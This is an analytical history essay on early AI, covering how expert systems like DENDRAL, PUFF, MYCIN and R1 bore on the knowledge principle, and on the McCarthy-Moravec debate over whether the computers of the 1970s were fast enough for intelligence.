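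## Expert systems and the principle that knowledge is the source of power

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford thought a program with enough expert knowledge would need very little computing to perform well. Their evidence came from expert systems that solved difficult practical problems on ordinary laboratory computers. The earliest was DENDRAL, which they began in 1965.

### DENDRAL's general and special methods

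Chemists often study an unknown compound with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart with a beam of electrons and records the masses of the fragments. DENDRAL had to work out which arrangement of atoms would produce those fragments. One part of the program listed the arrangements that the rules of chemistry allow, and another predicted each one's fragments and compared them with the recorded ones. This general method worked for any molecule without rings, but there were too many candidates and each took too long to test. The atoms in leucine, an amino acid, can form about 10,000 different molecules.

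The group then asked chemists how they solved such problems, and wrote rules for particular families of compounds. A ketone, for example, contains a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom, with a carbon chain on each side. The molecule tends to break on one side or the other of this pair. The pair has a mass of 28 and stays with the fragment in both cases, so the two fragments' masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. Once the program has found two such masses, it can calculate the mass of each chain and skip every structure that does not fit. For the ketone 3-octanone, this left 4 candidates out of 698.

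Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971), in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, estimated that special methods solved problems about amines up to 30,000 times as fast as the DENDRAL program's most general methods. An average amine problem took half a second. By comparison, PDP-10 processors became only about five times as fast between 1967 and 1975.

The group's claims about knowledge became stronger over the years. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, credited much of DENDRAL's power to its chemical knowledge. The 1971 paper contains the better-known statement that general problem solvers are "too weak" to be the basis of high-performance programs, on the grounds that people are also poor at solving problems outside their speciality. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra.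 Feigenbaum and colleagues presented this view as one of two extremes and argued for combining them. In DENDRAL, the special rules guided the general method's search, and the general method was used alone on chemical families that had no rules.

Six years later, *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) quoted the "too weak" passage as the group's own view, without this qualification. Feigenbaum wrote that intelligent programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He thought their success depended mainly on specialist knowledge and much less on the power of the reasoning method.

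### How PUFF diagnosed lung disease

Feigenbaum's new example was PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. All its medical knowledge was in 55 rules. According to rule 31, a patient probably has emphysema if four conditions hold:

- The airways are at least mildly obstructed.
- There is at least a mild defect in the passage of gas from the lungs into the blood.
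- The total capacity of the lungs is at least 110 percent of the predicted value.
- The share of that capacity still full of air after breathing out is at least 10 percentage points higher than predicted.

The rule gives its conclusion a certainty of 0.9.

PUFF used a method called backward chaining, working backwards from the question it had to answer. To find the type of lung disease, it looked for rules that drew a conclusion about the type, such as rule 31, and then checked their conditions. Lung capacity came directly from the measuring instrument, but PUFF had to infer the severity of the obstruction, so it looked for rules that drew a conclusion about severity and checked their conditions too. It continued until it reached measurements or facts from the patient's record.

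Feigenbaum published the results for a heavy smoker whose doctor suspected bronchitis. The patient's lung capacity was 127 percent of the predicted value, and the share of air left after breathing out was 21 points too high. Two measurements each indicated moderately severe obstruction with a certainty of 0.7. PUFF combined them into a certainty of 0.91, treating the second as removing 70 percent of the doubt left by the first. The passage of gas into the blood was also poor, so all four conditions held. PUFF reported emphysema and, based on other rules, bronchitis.

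To write PUFF's rules, engineers went through 100 cases with a lung specialist. They added each rule to the program, ran more cases, and corrected the rules when the specialist disagreed with the result. This took less than 50 hours with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering, partly because they reused the reasoning program from MYCIN. They then tested PUFF on 150 new cases. Its diagnoses agreed with expert interpretations in roughly 90 to 100 percent of them, depending on the disease and on whether the severity had to match exactly or only within one degree.

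This shows that PUFF could imitate an expert, as intended, but not how often the expert was right. The task needed little computing. If each of the 55 rules had four conditions and each condition took 1,000 instructions to check, a 1-MIPS computer could check them all in about a fifth of a second, and a machine a million times faster would have given the same diagnoses.

### MYCIN and R1

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a more careful test of MYCIN's advice, based on the records of ten patients with meningitis whom a doctor had selected as difficult and varied cases. For each case, MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the patient's own doctor recommended treatments. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the treatments without being told who had recommended them or that one of the ten sources was a computer program.

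The judges found 65 percent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for a medical student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection. But the best specialist got 62.5 percent, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases the study's main limitation. The results are good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists at this task, but not enough to show that it was better.

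MYCIN also used a simple method, backward chaining. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a 1984 book about the project, calls it a strong result that this method was adequate for expert-level reasoning. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms, and a patient might have several infections at once. There are more than three billion ways to choose six organisms from the list. MYCIN avoided this combinatorial explosion by considering an organism only when evidence pointed to it, so a faster computer would have had no huge search to speed up.

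MYCIN gave good advice, but that was not enough to make it useful in a hospital. Its developers planned to test it on the wards but never did, and they retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

R1 became a commercial success configuring orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. A VAX typically had about 90 components, and someone had to check that each order was complete and decide where every part should go. Three attempts to automate this had failed before John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon began a joint project with the company in 1978. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that the prototype of early 1980 had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. It made mistakes, and the company almost cancelled the project three times. After more than 50 person-years of work, R1 had about 3,500 rules and handled over 97 percent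 of orders for VAX-11 systems. The company reportedly recovered its development cost every few months.

### The knowledge principle

By the late 1980s, Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat thought that such results justified a general law. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), they called it the knowledge principle: a system performs at a high level of competence primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use. They counted methods, representations and heuristics as knowledge, as well as facts. They insisted on "specific" because they thought that only a small part of this knowledge could be made general without losing most of its power.

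Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum described three thresholds that a program crosses as it gains knowledge of a task. At the well-formedness threshold, it has just enough knowledge to state the problem. Each further piece of knowledge then helps more than the one before, until the program reaches the competence threshold and performs like a typical practitioner. After that, more knowledge helps mainly with rare cases, and at the total expert threshold the program can handle almost all of those too. They estimated that for many useful tasks, a program needs only 50 to 1,000 rules to become competent, and the same number again to get most of the way to the last threshold.

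Lenat and Feigenbaum added a hypothesis that they called "Knowledge is All There Is". They argued that a strategy for deciding what to do next is itself knowledge, which a standard program can apply like any other. Intelligence therefore would not also require some sophisticated, undiscovered way of controlling a program's reasoning. DENDRAL, MYCIN and R1 support this view for narrow tasks, but nobody had yet built a program with broad intelligence to test it on.

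Their account of the thresholds gives computing power a larger role than the principle does. They said knowledge has a strong advantage over search only up to the competence threshold. They thought the two were fairly evenly balanced among experts, since otherwise ordinary practitioners would already have learned what the experts know. If so, a faster computer could help a competent program become an expert one.

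They also suggested that enough knowledge could let a computer quickly solve an NP-complete problem, such as one of the packing or scheduling problems in Karp's 1972 paper. Taken literally, this would mean a fast method for all of Karp's problems. More plausibly, knowledge lets a program recognise the easy cases, which include most practical ones.

### One molecule out of 43 million

Lenat and Feigenbaum illustrated the principle with a DENDRAL problem. The task was to find the structure of a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. They listed how many candidates remained as DENDRAL used each additional source of information:

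| Source of information | Candidates left | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Topology (limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 | |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 | 2.9 |
| Heuristics for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 | 11.5 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 | 1,074,648 |

They pointed out that a computer with 43 million processors, which might exist by 1995, could perhaps make a blind search 43 million times faster. But even in 1965, a programmer could have talked to the chemists who routinely solved such problems and put their knowledge into a program.

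The comparison is misleading because the first three reductions in the table cut the number of candidates by a factor of only 40. The rest of the reduction comes from NMR, a separate laboratory measurement. NMR can show how many methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogen atoms attached) a molecule has, and whether each group is joined to another carbon atom or to the nitrogen. The rules for interpreting NMR can't be used until a chemist has made the measurement.

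The same example appears in the 1971 paper, where it has 14,715,813 possible structures. The mass spectrum alone narrowed these to 1,284,792, and Feigenbaum and colleagues remarked that human experts did no better without NMR. Talking to chemists would therefore not have been enough. Even with 43 million processors, a program could only have checked the structures against the mass spectrum faster, and it still could not have determined which of the more than one million remaining structures was right.

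The NMR measurement makes the problem easy. The molecule has three methyl groups, two of them joined to the nitrogen atom. Nitrogen forms three bonds, so the third bond must lead to the remaining 18 carbon atoms. Each branch of such a chain ends in a methyl group, and only one methyl group is left, so the chain has no branches. Only one structure fits, and this reasoning does not use the mass spectrum.

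Brute force would work too. If a program needed 1,000 instructions to list each structure and check its methyl groups, a 1-MIPS computer could go through all 14.7 million structures in about four hours.

No one can divide the credit exactly between data and knowledge, because a measurement is useless without a way to interpret it. In his 1977 paper, Feigenbaum described NMR as an additional source of "data and knowledge" and said that a simple theory was enough to interpret it. The order of the rows also matters, because NMR would get the credit for the whole reduction from 14.7 million to one if it came straight after valences. In this example, most of the gain came from new data, which took only a little knowledge to use.

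The results for ketones are a better measure of what knowledge could do, because the special rules for ketones used the same mass spectrum as the general method. They cut the longest lists from 1,936 structures to between 4 and 7, a reduction of a few hundred times. The 30,000-fold speed-up for amines is harder to interpret because the special methods for amines included rules for NMR. A gain of a few hundred times is far less than 43 million, but still much more than the group could have got by buying a newer PDP-10.

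### Brittleness

Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that expert systems were brittle, meaning they worked well within their subject and failed badly just outside it. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They also imagined a program that scheduled work in a factory where someone had accidentally drilled a hole through the base of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine could still handle large parts, but that small ones might fall through the hole. A typical expert system could not adapt, because its designers had left out what experts did not normally need to think about.

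Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that programs needed more knowledge to cope when their specific rules failed. A program could then do what a person does and fall back on general facts or on an analogy with something familiar. They estimated that this would require just under a million entries, which would take about 200 person-years of work and cost $50 million. Lenat had already begun to build such a collection, called Cyc. They conceded that they had less evidence for this proposal than for the knowledge principle.

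The proposal also made computing power more important, as Hillis had warned that large stores of facts would. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. If each inference takes 1,000 instructions, a 1-MIPS computer would need more than 30 years to try them all. A sensible program would try only the relevant pairs, but it would need a way to find them. They suggested leaving this problem until their programs were finding analogies through large searches, and then asking how people avoid such searches.

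### The cost of getting knowledge

Getting the rules was slow. Feigenbaum called it the bottleneck in building expert systems, and thought that experts often could not explain what they did because they knew more than they realised. Bobrow and colleagues added that the best experts were usually the people their employers could least spare, and that textbooks left out many practical details. The team behind a program for interpreting measurements from oil wells found late in the project that their expert worked very differently from others in the field.

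PUFF's 55 rules took less than 20 person-weeks to write, but R1 gained fewer than 3,000 rules in more than 50 person-years, or about one per person per week. Much of that time presumably went into testing and rewriting. About 35 percent of the new rules covered new types of computer, so the work would continue as long as the company released new products.

One answer was to have programs find the rules. By 1971 the DENDRAL group had a program that derived special rules for several families of compounds from the general theory of mass spectrometry. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, searched possible rules for ones that explained the spectra of known molecules. Feigenbaum reported that it found rules for a family of complex ringed molecules that chemists had not fully worked out, and that experts judged the rules excellent.

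These successes make it harder to treat knowledge as an alternative to computing, because both programs produced knowledge by computing. Lenat and Feigenbaum mentioned the view that knowledge is "Compiled Search", the stored results of past searches. They answered that many searches take a lot of effort, while storing the results takes little. Everyone knows about electricity, they wrote, but few people have flown a kite in a thunderstorm. This is a good reason to keep what has been learned, but someone still has to do the original search, and a faster computer can do more of it.

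Their best evidence that speed was not the obstacle came from Lenat's own learning programs. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, and looked for interesting new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of processor time on half a dozen subjects. Lenat had expected computing time to be Eurisko's final limit, but he concluded that the limit was its lack of the everyday knowledge that people share.

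Lenat's 3,000 hours of running Eurisko is one of the few cases in which someone gave a program of the period a great deal of computing and reported the result. It supports the claim that more computing was futile, at least for that program. But 3,000 hours is only 3,000 times as long as a one-hour run, and a computer a million times faster would have finished the same work in about 11 seconds. Lenat also did not test his diagnosis by adding the knowledge he thought was missing and running Eurisko again.

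### The choice of narrow tasks

Builders of expert systems chose their problems carefully. Bobrow and colleagues recommended tasks that take an expert an hour or two, and warned against any that depend mainly on common sense, which they called a "tar pit". They also advised against tasks that require understanding English, complicated spatial models or human intentions. The MYCIN team similarly advised that the program should choose from a fixed list of answers and that the subject should be narrow enough to cover in a reasonable time.

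This is sensible advice for anyone who wants a project to succeed, but success on tasks chosen this way shows little about the tasks left out. DENDRAL's creators later acknowledged that the program's success, at a time when general systems were failing, did not settle which approach was better (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, *DENDRAL*, 1993).

Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that most AI research concerned problems so small that hardware and search could overpower them, so the researchers never noticed how much knowledge mattered. This criticism is fair for work on toy problems, but it does not apply to Moravec, who was trying to steer a real cart around real obstacles.

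They also listed perceptual and motor tasks among those where their principle might not apply, or might even be harmful. They proposed describing perception and movement in enough detail for a program to understand people doing these things. But a program with a detailed description of seeing a chair still cannot find one in a television picture.

### What the principle implied about faster computers

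The knowledge principle is the strongest argument for putting knowledge ahead of computing power, at least for narrow subjects with willing experts. PUFF's designers took less than 20 person-weeks to build a program that could do something new. The $150,000 processor that Stanford wanted for its medical projects would not have added any rules to that program.

The principle also supports the claim that more computing power was futile for programs like PUFF, which had almost nothing to search. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted to extend this claim to AI in general, arguing that faster or more parallel machines save only a constant factor, while knowledge may slow the exponential growth of the search. A million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second, they wrote, because each experiment takes months and its results determine what to try next. That is a good argument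 against dividing some tasks among many processors, but it does not apply to thinking that a single faster processor could speed up.

They allowed an exception for tasks with a fixed level of performance, such as beating all humans at chess or understanding speech in real time. They said a large enough increase in speed could solve these tasks without their principle. This exception is wider than they seem to have realised, because human-level intelligence is also a fixed level of performance, and exponential growth is an obstacle only if the problems keep getting larger. They could still reply that the necessary increase in speed was impossibly large, but they would have needed an estimate to show it.

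The principle provides little support for the sufficiency claim, because PUFF and MYCIN show only that small computers were fast enough for small subjects. Even the builders of expert systems often found their machines too slow. The first version of the oil-well program was so slow that it had to be rewritten for a newer computer. Digital Equipment rewrote the language underlying R1 to make it fast enough for daily use, though Bobrow and colleagues thought the high-performance personal computers of 1986 might have made this unnecessary. They also reported that programs reasoning from first principles, for example about how a circuit works, were usually too slow for practical problems. Slow machines were therefore one reason practical expert systems relied on shallow rules, which made them brittle. Feigenbaum ended his 1977 paper with a list of problems facing the builders of such systems,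 the first of which was a lack of adequate hardware.

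## Why some researchers thought existing machines were fast enough

Expert systems showed that a small computer was enough for a narrow subject, but researchers who hoped for general intelligence needed a different reason to treat hardware as a side issue. McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues had offered one in 1955 in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, their plan for the project that gave the field its name. They admitted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

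By the 1970s Minsky and McCarthy worked in separate laboratories with much faster computers, and they disagreed about what AI still lacked. Minsky and his MIT colleague Papert thought that programs needed a vast amount of well-organised knowledge, while McCarthy, at Stanford, thought that researchers were missing some fundamental ideas. McCarthy no longer doubted that the hardware was good enough.

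### Power and knowledge at MIT

*Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) introduced the power strategy and the knowledge strategy while discussing theorem provers. These programs usually answered simple questions well when given a few statements, such as which pencils are at which desks and which desks are in which houses. Given more statements, they ground to "an exponential stop". Their designers could then follow the power strategy and look for more power of a general kind, or follow the knowledge strategy and look for better ways to use particular facts about pencils and desks.

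Minsky and Papert warned that nobody held either policy in its extreme form, and called the contrast "surely a caricature" of a more complicated trade-off that nobody yet knew how to discuss. Six years later, Goldstein and Papert quoted the two definitions without these warnings and wrote that the field had shifted from one strategy to the other. If power and knowledge trade off against each other, a laboratory has to work out how much more computing it could use, but if they are rival strategies and power has already failed, buying faster computers looks like a return to the failed strategy.

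The case for knowledge began with observations about human intelligence. Minsky and Papert suggested that a very intelligent person may use much the same general methods of thinking as anyone else, even a child, and may differ mainly in how he organises his knowledge. They estimated that a child takes fifteen minutes to learn to walk on stilts, but only five if told to keep pulling the stilts up.

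They could also point to working programs, such as one T. G. Evans wrote in 1964 to solve puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these?", where the letters stand for drawings of simple shapes. The program described how A differed from B and looked for the answer that differed from C in the same way. It did about as well on standard tests as fifteen-year-olds, which surprised people who had assumed so simple a theory could not match human performance. This is good evidence that a computer of the 1960s was fast enough for one task that seems to need intuition, though the program could do nothing else and did not improve with practice.

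Patrick Winston's program learned from examples. It described scenes of toy blocks as networks of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches". A teacher showed it an arch, with two upright blocks and a third across the top, and then a similar scene that was not an arch because the uprights touched. The program compared the two descriptions and added a rule that the uprights must not touch. It learned from a third scene that the uprights must support the top block, and from a fourth, with a wedge on top, that the top piece could be any prism.

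Four scenes were enough because the program already had the right concepts, including touching, supporting, and a class of prisms that covered both bricks and wedges. It also needed a good teacher, since the same scenes in the wrong order could have led it into errors it could not correct. Outside the world of toy blocks, someone would have had to supply far more concepts. Minsky and Papert thought it would take a small book to describe the common-sense knowledge needed for an ordinary problem like getting to the airport.

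The main alternative was to let a program adjust numerical weights slightly after each of many trials. Researchers had attractive methods for doing this in networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, but had not found equally good ones for several layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that no method of small successive improvements would work for several layers, but admitted that they could neither prove this nor state it properly. The question mattered because a method that did work would be uniform in their sense and could use as much computing as anyone gave it.

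Goldstein and Papert concluded that the field's fundamental difficulties "are not limitations due to hardware". Like the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, they believed that a young child already has the necessary hardware. The knowledge the child gains later includes general methods for solving problems and correcting mistakes, and a single such method can improve performance in many subjects at once. But the child starts with a human brain, so the argument cannot show how powerful a computer needs to be.

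Goldstein and Papert's exception for vision and speech, which they called "special purpose applications", is in tension with the 1971 report, where Minsky and Papert had argued that there was little merit in treating perception as separate from the rest of thought. They had worked on vision because they expected its methods to carry over to other problems. If they were right, a shortage of computing power for vision also handicapped research on intelligence in general.

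### Frames and the tickled girl

Goldstein and Papert used the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather" to explain what they meant by a representation problem. English grammar allows either that John used the feather or that the girl had it, but most listeners assume that John used it. If the sentence ends "with the funny nose" instead, they assume the nose belongs to the girl, although the grammar is the same.

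A program with only grammar rules can list both readings of each sentence but has no basis for choosing between them. A computer a million times faster would produce the list sooner but would not help the program choose. The program needs the fact that people tickle each other with feathers and not with noses, and it has to find this fact when it reaches the word "with".

MIT's proposed solution was the frame, which Minsky (1974) defined in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* as a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. The top of the frame holds whatever is always true of the situation. The slots below it hold the details of a particular case, and each slot can have conditions on what goes into it. Most slots start with a default, a likely value that the program uses until it receives contrary information.

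In Goldstein and Papert's example, the word "tickle" has a frame with slots for the person who tickles, the victim and the instrument. The frame lists feathers as typical instruments, so the feather fits the instrument slot and the nose does not. In the frame for "girl", a nose fits as part of her appearance, but a feather is not a default feature. A listener can override these defaults. If an earlier sentence described a girl with a large feather on her hat, "with the feather" may identify which girl John tickled.

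Some of this already worked in a program called MARGIE, which used a parser by Riesbeck and attached similar expectations to individual words. It interpreted "John gave Mary a beating" to mean that John had moved his hand, not that Mary now owned something.

The example shows that speed is useless to a program that lacks the relevant knowledge, but not that a program with the knowledge needs little speed. Minsky himself worried about speed. People seem to see a whole room at a glance, and many of his readers thought that a series of symbolic steps would be too slow to explain this. Minsky hoped that frames would be "the secret of speed", because a program could retrieve a large, ready-made structure all at once instead of building it from small pieces.

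Minsky illustrated this with a cube. A viewer first sees faces A and B, then moves to the right, so that A disappears and a new face, C, appears. A program that starts from scratch has to work out B again as well as C, and it loses A. Minsky's version has a frame for each viewpoint, linked by the movements between them. Given the direction of movement, the program can carry B over to the new frame, keep A in a slot for hidden faces, and work out only C. If the viewer moves back, the program returns to the first frame "without any perceptual computation at all".

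Frames save a lot of work when the viewer goes back and forth, but on the first move they only reduce the number of faces to analyse from two to one. The program still has to analyse each new face from the picture, which is the kind of work Moravec had measured. Minsky agreed that parallel processing had obvious potential for detecting simple features such as textures and signs of depth or motion, and he could imagine using it to group features into objects. But he suspected that it had fundamental limits at higher levels of thought, because a complicated problem demands nearly full attention to different parts at different times. Like Lenat and Feigenbaum's example of a million cancer researchers, this is a reason to doubt the value of many processors, but not of one faster processor.

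Frames would also have used a great deal of memory. Minsky imagined a huge collection of them in permanent storage, with a network for finding a replacement when one did not fit. He gave no numbers, but if a person had 100,000 frames of 50 words each, they would fill 5 million words of memory, about 19 times as much as a PDP-10 program could address. Minsky also apologised for often proposing representations without specifying the processes that would use them. His paper gave no way to work out how fast a computer would have to be, so it could not support a claim that existing ones were fast enough.

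### Studying intelligence apart from the machine

Hardware also seemed unimportant because of a more general idea, that intelligent processes could be understood independently of the physical system that carries them out. Goldstein and Papert described this understanding as the field's theoretical goal. Newell and Simon (1975) stated a similar idea as a hypothesis in their Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*.

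Allen Newell and Herbert Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, expressions made of symbols, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. The symbols are physical patterns, which can be made in any material. An expression can refer to an object in the world or to a process the system can carry out. General-purpose computers closely resemble such systems. According to the physical symbol system hypothesis, such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

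Newell and Simon's hypothesis that physical symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence did not imply that existing computers were fast enough. They explained that any such system "of sufficient size" can be organised to show general intelligence, and they expected intelligent behaviour only "within some limits of speed and complexity", but they specified neither the size nor the limits. They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which identifies the kind of cause doctors should look for. Moravec could have accepted the hypothesis and still believed that a PDP-10 was a million times too slow. In the same lecture, Newell and Simon themselves attributed part of people's superiority at perceptual tasks to the special parallel structure of the eye and ear.

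The number of steps in a process matters even if the process does not depend on the material that carries it out. Long multiplication is the same procedure on paper and in a computer, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes a hundred single-digit multiplications in either case. If thinking is a process in this sense, the number of steps it takes determines how fast a machine has to be.

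In *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) proposed a new level for describing computers. Engineers already describe them at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to the symbols in a program. People can work at one level while knowing almost nothing about the others, and most programmers never think about circuits. At Newell's level, which is above the symbols, an observer considers only a system's goals, its possible actions and what it knows. The observer predicts that if the system knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. People ordinarily predict one another this way. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, we expect her to arrive, without any theory of her brain.

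Newell deliberately left computation out of the knowledge level. Knowledge at this level is unlimited and includes everything that follows from it, so a player who knows the rules of chess also knows the best move in every position. A PDP-10 and a computer a million times faster are the same system at this level if they have the same goals, actions and knowledge. Newell called the description "radically incomplete" for such reasons. He noted that it poorly predicts what a person will know after briefly studying a new set of mathematical axioms. To find out what a system can work out before it has to act, an observer must look one level down, at how it processes symbols.

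Neither idea therefore implies anything about how much computation intelligence needs, but both may help explain why so few people tried to find out. A researcher who wanted to describe what an intelligent system must know could leave its speed to computer engineers, much as programmers leave circuit design to them.

Newell was also uneasy about his colleagues' tendency to give representation "a somewhat magical role". His example was a puzzle. If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A program that tries every arrangement faces an enormous search. Counting colours makes the answer obvious. Opposite corners are the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it because each one covers a square of each colour. Yet nobody knew how to make a program find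 this representation itself, or even how to state that task in a form a program could work on.

On a small board, a fast enough computer can solve the puzzle without the insight. A complete 8 by 8 board can be covered with dominoes in about 13 million ways, so an exhaustive search of the damaged board would be slow on a PDP-10 but quick on a computer a million times faster. A complete 16 by 16 board has more than 10^30 coverings. Even the faster computer could not search them all in the age of the universe, but counting the squares of each colour would still be easy. Representation is therefore decisive for large problems with this kind of hidden structure, but Newell's puzzle does not show how many everyday problems are like that.

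Experts on representation were also far from a solution. Newell described a long questionnaire that two researchers had sent to people working on the subject. The 80 or so replies showed no agreement on any substantive question, and one person called standard practice "the scandal of AI". This supports the view that the field badly needed ideas, but it also means that nobody was in a good position to know how much computing those ideas would take.

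### McCarthy's missing ideas

The MIT researchers denied only that hardware was the fundamental difficulty. McCarthy went further in his May 1976 *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, where he said he believed existing hardware was already good enough. He doubted that current ideas would be enough even on machines a billion times faster, but he admitted that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

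These opinions are compatible if some program would make a PDP-10 intelligent but nobody in 1976 had the ideas needed to write it. McCarthy and Moravec nearly agreed on the last point, and McCarthy gave no reason for laboratories to avoid faster machines.

McCarthy's comments also give a reason to distrust estimates based on the brain. Moravec had pointed out that all but the smallest animals have networks of neurons, and took this as a sign that such networks have advantages. McCarthy replied that evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer could. He was discussing neurons, but the same reasoning applies to computing power. The brain's computing power is enough for intelligence, but a designer might manage with much less.

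Existing machines were plainly fast enough for some tasks. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy mentioned repeating a list of digits from memory, which correlates well with other intellectual abilities in people but is trivial for even a very limited computer. A PDP-10 could also multiply numbers far faster than any person, though by Moravec's figures it had a millionth of a brain's power. But nobody had found a method for vision that needed so little computation. McCarthy's argument is compatible with a true requirement of either a tenth or a millionth of a brain's power, and a PDP-10 would have been sufficient only in the second case.

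McCarthy's confidence in existing machines rested on his view of AI research. In 1978, he described the scientific part of the field as discovering which intellectual mechanisms are needed to solve various problems. Almost thirty years later, he cited a psychologist's suggestion that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ in quantities, which McCarthy took to mean quantities such as speed and short-term memory. Computers, he wrote, had plenty of speed and memory but only those mechanisms that programmers understood well enough to put in. He still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

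McCarthy also wrote that when a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. This position is very hard to test, because a program's failure and its success through sheer speed would both count as evidence that its designers lack ideas. It also depends on an efficient method always existing, which is the point in dispute.

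In a talk titled *AI will be simple*, McCarthy gave a historical argument for expecting such methods. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole invented 150 years later. Boole did not invent the logic of "all" and "some". These ideas needed no equipment, and they look easy once someone has had them. McCarthy said that if AI takes 200 years, the hardest part of the textbook to write will be explaining why nobody thought of it earlier.

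The history of logic shows that people can overlook a simple idea for a very long time, and that faster machines would not necessarily have helped. But the example suits McCarthy's argument, which was about abilities that he thought we could observe in our own minds, though we do so badly. People cannot observe the early stages of vision, in which the nervous system repeats simple operations over a million points.

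In his 1976 essay, Moravec complained of "scientific snobbery" among the field's most influential people. In his view, they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics and expected that once they found the laws of intelligence, building efficient machines would be trivial. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that existing hardware could seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". The eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, and he thought this alone would overwhelm the computers of the time. That would rule out real-time vision, but it leaves open whether those computers could process the same images more slowly.

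### A picture that takes two days

By Moravec's figures, one image needed a thousand operations, each taking 160 seconds on a PDP-10, for a total of 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy expected the new KL-10 to cut this to 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. He wrote that the brute-force solution of the vision problem "should be demonstrable", and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

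The challenge tests whether researchers lacked ideas or only speed. If they lacked only speed, they could run the complete program on a single photograph, wait two days, and get the right description of what was in it. If nobody could do this, they lacked something else. The times also favor Moravec's side of the argument, because they leave out his roughly tenfold reduction for unnecessary operations. With that reduction, the KL-10 would finish in less than an hour, and McCarthy thought the reduction should be larger.

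The practical obstacles were not serious enough to excuse Moravec. At six bits per pixel, the picture alone would fill nearly two thirds of the memory that a PDP-10 program could address, so the program would have had to keep its intermediate results on disk. The undiscounted run would also have used almost as much processor time as the whole DENDRAL project did in a typical month. That is a lot for one picture, but a laboratory could have spent that much time once to settle such an important question.

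The best reply is that research needs many runs. Someone has to choose the operations, put them in order, and set their thresholds, and will get most of this wrong at first. Using McCarthy's times, a thousand attempts would take:

| Computer | One attempt | A thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| KA-10 | 44 hours | 5 years |
| KL-10 | 9 hours | 1 year |
| A million times as fast as the KA-10 | 0.16 seconds | 3 minutes |

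This assumes that nobody else is using the computer and that each attempt needs only one picture. A method that finds the chair in one photograph may miss it in the next. With a hundred test pictures for every attempt, the KL-10 would need a century, while the fastest machine in the table would need less than five hours. In his essay, Moravec similarly argued that simulating his proposed parallel computer on an ordinary one would be nearly useless, because it would be so slow that people could try only a few trivial programs.

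Newell and Simon thought AI experiments needed little repetition. They said that nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover to learn that it has failed to overcome the combinatorial explosion, because a few runs and a look inside the program reveal the flaw. This is reasonable for a theorem prover, whose designers can identify why it fails. But a vision program can fail because of a shadow or a slightly wrong threshold, and its designers may need many pictures to tell whether the method or the setting is at fault. When Moravec worked on his cart, he often needed tens of pictures to see the effect of a change.

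McCarthy's side could answer that people should start with smaller pictures. A thousand operations on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels would take a KL-10 about 33 minutes, so a thousand attempts would take about 23 days of computing. A determined researcher with generous access to the machine could manage that, at least for one picture at a time, so slow computers made such research painful but not impossible.

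The reply also implies McCarthy's main point. If researchers needed thousands of attempts to find out which operations to run, they did not yet know a brute-force solution. Moravec was guessing at the operations in his estimate beyond the first few layers of the visual system. McCarthy called the statement that there were known brute-force solutions to most AI problems "simply false", and for vision he was right. Moravec nevertheless repeated the statement word for word in the 1978 version of his essay.

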